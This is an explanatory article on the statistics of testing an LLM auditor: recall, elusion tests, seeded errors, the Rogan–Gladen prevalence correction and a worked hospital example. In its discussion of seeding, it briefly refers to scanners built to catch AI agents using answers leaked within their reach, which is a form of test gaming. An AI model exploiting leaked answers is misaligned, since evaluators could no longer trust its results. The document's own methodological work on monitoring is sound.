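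The most direct remedy is to check a random sample of unflagged documents. Auditor A left 8,920 documents unflagged, 10 of them flawed. A random check of 500 would find 0.56 errors on average, and none about 56% of the time. If it found none, the error rate among the unflagged documents could still be as high as 0.76%, or about 68 missed errors, so recall could be anywhere from 57% to 100%. If it found one, the interval for recall would be about 47% to 97%.

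Lawyers who use software to search large collections for relevant documents call such a check an elusion test. *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR*, from ACEDS, a professional association in that field, notes that these tests are becoming the preferred form of validation, partly because random samples of the whole collection become burdensome when relevant documents are rare. But the percentage they yield is easy to misread. Auditor B missed 60 of the 100 errors, yet only 0.6% of the documents it passed were flawed. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) similarly warns that, at a prevalence of 1%, proving that missed items make up no more than 0.5% of the collection guarantees a recall of only 50%.

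ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* adds that an elusion test alone can overestimate recall, and recommends also sampling documents that people have already reviewed. In testing an LLM auditor, sampling the flags that people have already reviewed would catch cases where a tired reviewer dismissed a correct flag or confirmed a false one.

A stratified check concentrates on the unflagged documents that are most likely to contain errors. Suppose a second model marks 892 of auditor A's 8,920 unflagged documents as doubtful, and these contain 8 of the 10 missed errors. Checking 400 of the doubtful documents and 100 of the other 8,028 would find 3.6 errors on average, more than six times as many as a purely random check of 500. However, the estimate for the larger group would be imprecise because so few of its documents are checked. If the 100 contained no errors, the group could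 still contain nearly 300, and a single error among the 100 would add about 80 to the estimated total.

Such weights can change estimated recall considerably. One of Mohl and colleagues' scanners caught 9 of the 10 confirmed cases of broken tools, but the team estimated its recall at 74%, with an interval of 42% to 100%. Their published rates are consistent with giving each reviewed record that the scanner passed about 3.3 times the weight of each one it flagged, presumably because they reviewed a smaller share of the passed records. With that weighting, the single miss lowers recall by much more than 10 percentage points. The reviewers could also see the scanner's output, which may have influenced their judgement.

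A second model can also make a much larger check practical. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Counting the Uncounted*, searched about 5 million Texas crash reports for mentions of pregnancy. A keyword search flagged 6,840 reports, and a model confirmed 5,333. To estimate how many the keywords had missed, the same model read a random tenth of the remaining reports, nearly 500,000. People then checked only the reports the model classified as positive or borderline. The final estimate was 5,467 crashes, so the keywords had missed about 130. This method can't detect pregnancies that both the keywords and the model missed, and an auditor and a second language model may well miss the same errors.

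The third option is to add known errors to the documents being audited. If a company adds 100 errors and the auditor catches 80, the interval for recall is 71% to 87%. A random check of unflagged documents would have to cover far more documents to match that precision. But recall on injected errors may differ from recall on real ones. When Mohl and colleagues developed their scanners, they created artificial violations, and the scanners almost always caught the blatant ones, which were also much less realistic. In other attempts, the agents often ignored the leaked answers placed within their reach, which left little to detect.

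Seeding also changes what it measures if the auditor or its reviewers notice that errors have become more common. Someone must also remove every seeded error before the documents are used. Seeding is therefore best for detecting changes, such as a fall in recall after a model update. A random check of unflagged documents, even one too small to estimate recall well, can reveal when recall is far lower than estimated. If 1,000 of the documents that auditor A left unflagged contained errors, a check of 500 unflagged documents would find about 56 of them.

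### Estimating prevalence from an auditor's flags

To reweight a test, a company needs to know roughly how many of its documents are flawed. The share that the auditor flags, *q*, is a poor substitute because it includes false alarms and leaves out missed errors:

*q* = *p* × recall + (1 − *p*) × FPR = FPR + *p* × (recall − FPR)

Solving for *p* gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

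*p* = (*q* − FPR) / (recall − FPR)

Auditor A has a recall of 90% and an FPR of 10%, and it flags 10.8% of documents. The correction gives (10.8 − 10)/(90 − 10), or 1%, which is the true prevalence.

The result is only this good because the FPR is known exactly. Suppose the company had estimated it from 1,000 clean documents, of which the auditor flagged 100. The Wilson interval for the FPR is then 8.3% to 12.0%. At 8.3%, the estimated prevalence would be 3.1%, and at 12.0% it would be below zero. Nearly all of the flags are false alarms, so a small mistake about the FPR is as large as the prevalence itself. For a different auditor with a recall of 60% and an FPR of 0.1%, doubling the assumed FPR would only change the estimate from 1% to 0.8%.

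Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend the correction for language models that grade other models' answers. They give its approximate variance, which with errors as the positive class is

[ *q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/*m*₀ + *p*² × recall(1 − recall)/*m*₁ ] / (recall − FPR)²

Here *n* is the number of documents audited, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of clean and flawed items used to measure the FPR and recall. For auditor A, with 10,000 documents, 1,000 clean items and 100 flawed ones, the standard error of the prevalence estimate is 1.2 percentage points, which is larger than the prevalence. Uncertainty in the FPR accounts for 90% of the variance, and uncertainty in recall for about 0.1%. Someone who only wants to estimate a low prevalence should therefore put almost all of the labelling effort into clean items.

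The denominator is Youden's J squared, so the correction also becomes unstable when an auditor barely separates flawed items from clean ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examined two judges that graded two models' answers to biology questions. Both judges had a much lower J on one model's answers than on the other's. Correcting both models' scores with the same recall and FPR produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse.

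Other recent uses of the correction have run into its limits.

- *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had only three labelled items with which to measure specificity on one dataset, and three of the four corrected rates there were negative.
- *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge with an FPR of 3 in 94 to detect similar review comments, and set the estimate to zero whenever the judge flagged less than 3.2% of pairs. The Wilson interval for that FPR is 1.1% to 9.0%, so a rate of similar comments of a few per cent would be hard to distinguish from none.
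- In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), 30 of 35 corrected accuracy scores were above 100%. For 28 of them the whole interval was too, which the paper attributes to the correction itself and not to sampling noise. More labels would not solve that problem.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the Rogan–Gladen estimator for LLM judges. An alternative, prediction-powered inference, starts from the error rate in a sample labelled by people and adjusts it using the auditor's verdicts on the full set. Fiedler compared the two and found that prediction-powered inference coped better with weak judges. But Lee and colleagues show that it can be biased if the labelled sample differs from the full set, whereas the Rogan–Gladen correction needs only recall and the FPR to be the same in both. This is an advantage when errors are rare, because it allows a test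 set enriched with errors. At an error rate of 1%, a random sample of 1,000 documents would contain only about 10 errors.

Rafe and Das avoided the problem by applying the correction only to the reports that the keyword search had flagged, 78% of which mentioned a pregnancy. They explain that the correction would have been invalid if applied to all 5 million reports. At a prevalence of about one in a thousand, an FPR of 0.1% would produce about 5,000 false positives, almost as many as there were real cases.

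An organisation that checks every flag can do something similar. Once people have removed the false alarms, the FPR drops out of the formula, and prevalence is the number of confirmed errors divided by recall and by the number of documents. Auditor A's 90 confirmed errors, divided by a recall of 90%, give 100 errors in 10,000 documents. If recall on real errors were only 45%, the estimate would be 200. That uncertainty is serious, but much smaller than a range from below zero to three times the true value.

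The same reasoning applies when an auditor finds no errors. Mohl and colleagues calculate how many items it must read before its users can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% are flawed, assuming that people check every flag. An auditor with perfect recall would need to read 59 items, and one with 50% recall would need to read 119. For the same confidence that fewer than 1% are flawed, they would need to read about 300 and 600 items, respectively.

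### An example of a complete set of results

Suppose a hospital tests an auditor on 1,000 reports, 200 of which contain an injected error. The auditor catches 164 of the errors and flags 12 of the 800 clean reports.

| | Count | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 164/200 | 82.0% | 76–87% |
| FPR | 12/800 | 1.5% | 0.9–2.6% |

The hospital thinks about 1% of its reports contain an error but isn't sure, so it also calculates the results for 0.3% and 3%. The lower end of each precision range combines the lower limit for recall with the upper limit for the FPR, and the upper end does the reverse, which makes the ranges somewhat wider than 95% intervals.

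| Prevalence | 20% (the test) | 3% | 1% (expected) | 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 93% (88–96%) | 63% (47–76%) | 36% (23–50%) | 14% (8–23%) |
| Accuracy | 95.2% | 98.0% | 98.3% | 98.5% |
| Never-flag accuracy | 80.0% | 97.0% | 99.0% | 99.7% |
| Flags per 10,000 reports | 1,760 | 392 | 231 | 174 |
| Errors caught | 1,640 | 246 | 82 | 25 |
| Errors missed | 360 | 54 | 18 | 5 |

At the expected prevalence, the auditor is probably less accurate than one that never flags anything. But staff would find 82 of every 100 errors by checking 231 reports, or about 2.8 reports per error found.

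The hospital should also state the model version, the prompt and the source of the clean reports, and say that the errors were injected. If the auditor caught only 41% of natural errors, half its recall in the test, its accuracy at 1% prevalence would fall by 0.4 points, to 97.9%. But its precision would fall to 22%, and it would miss 59 of every 100 errors instead of 18.
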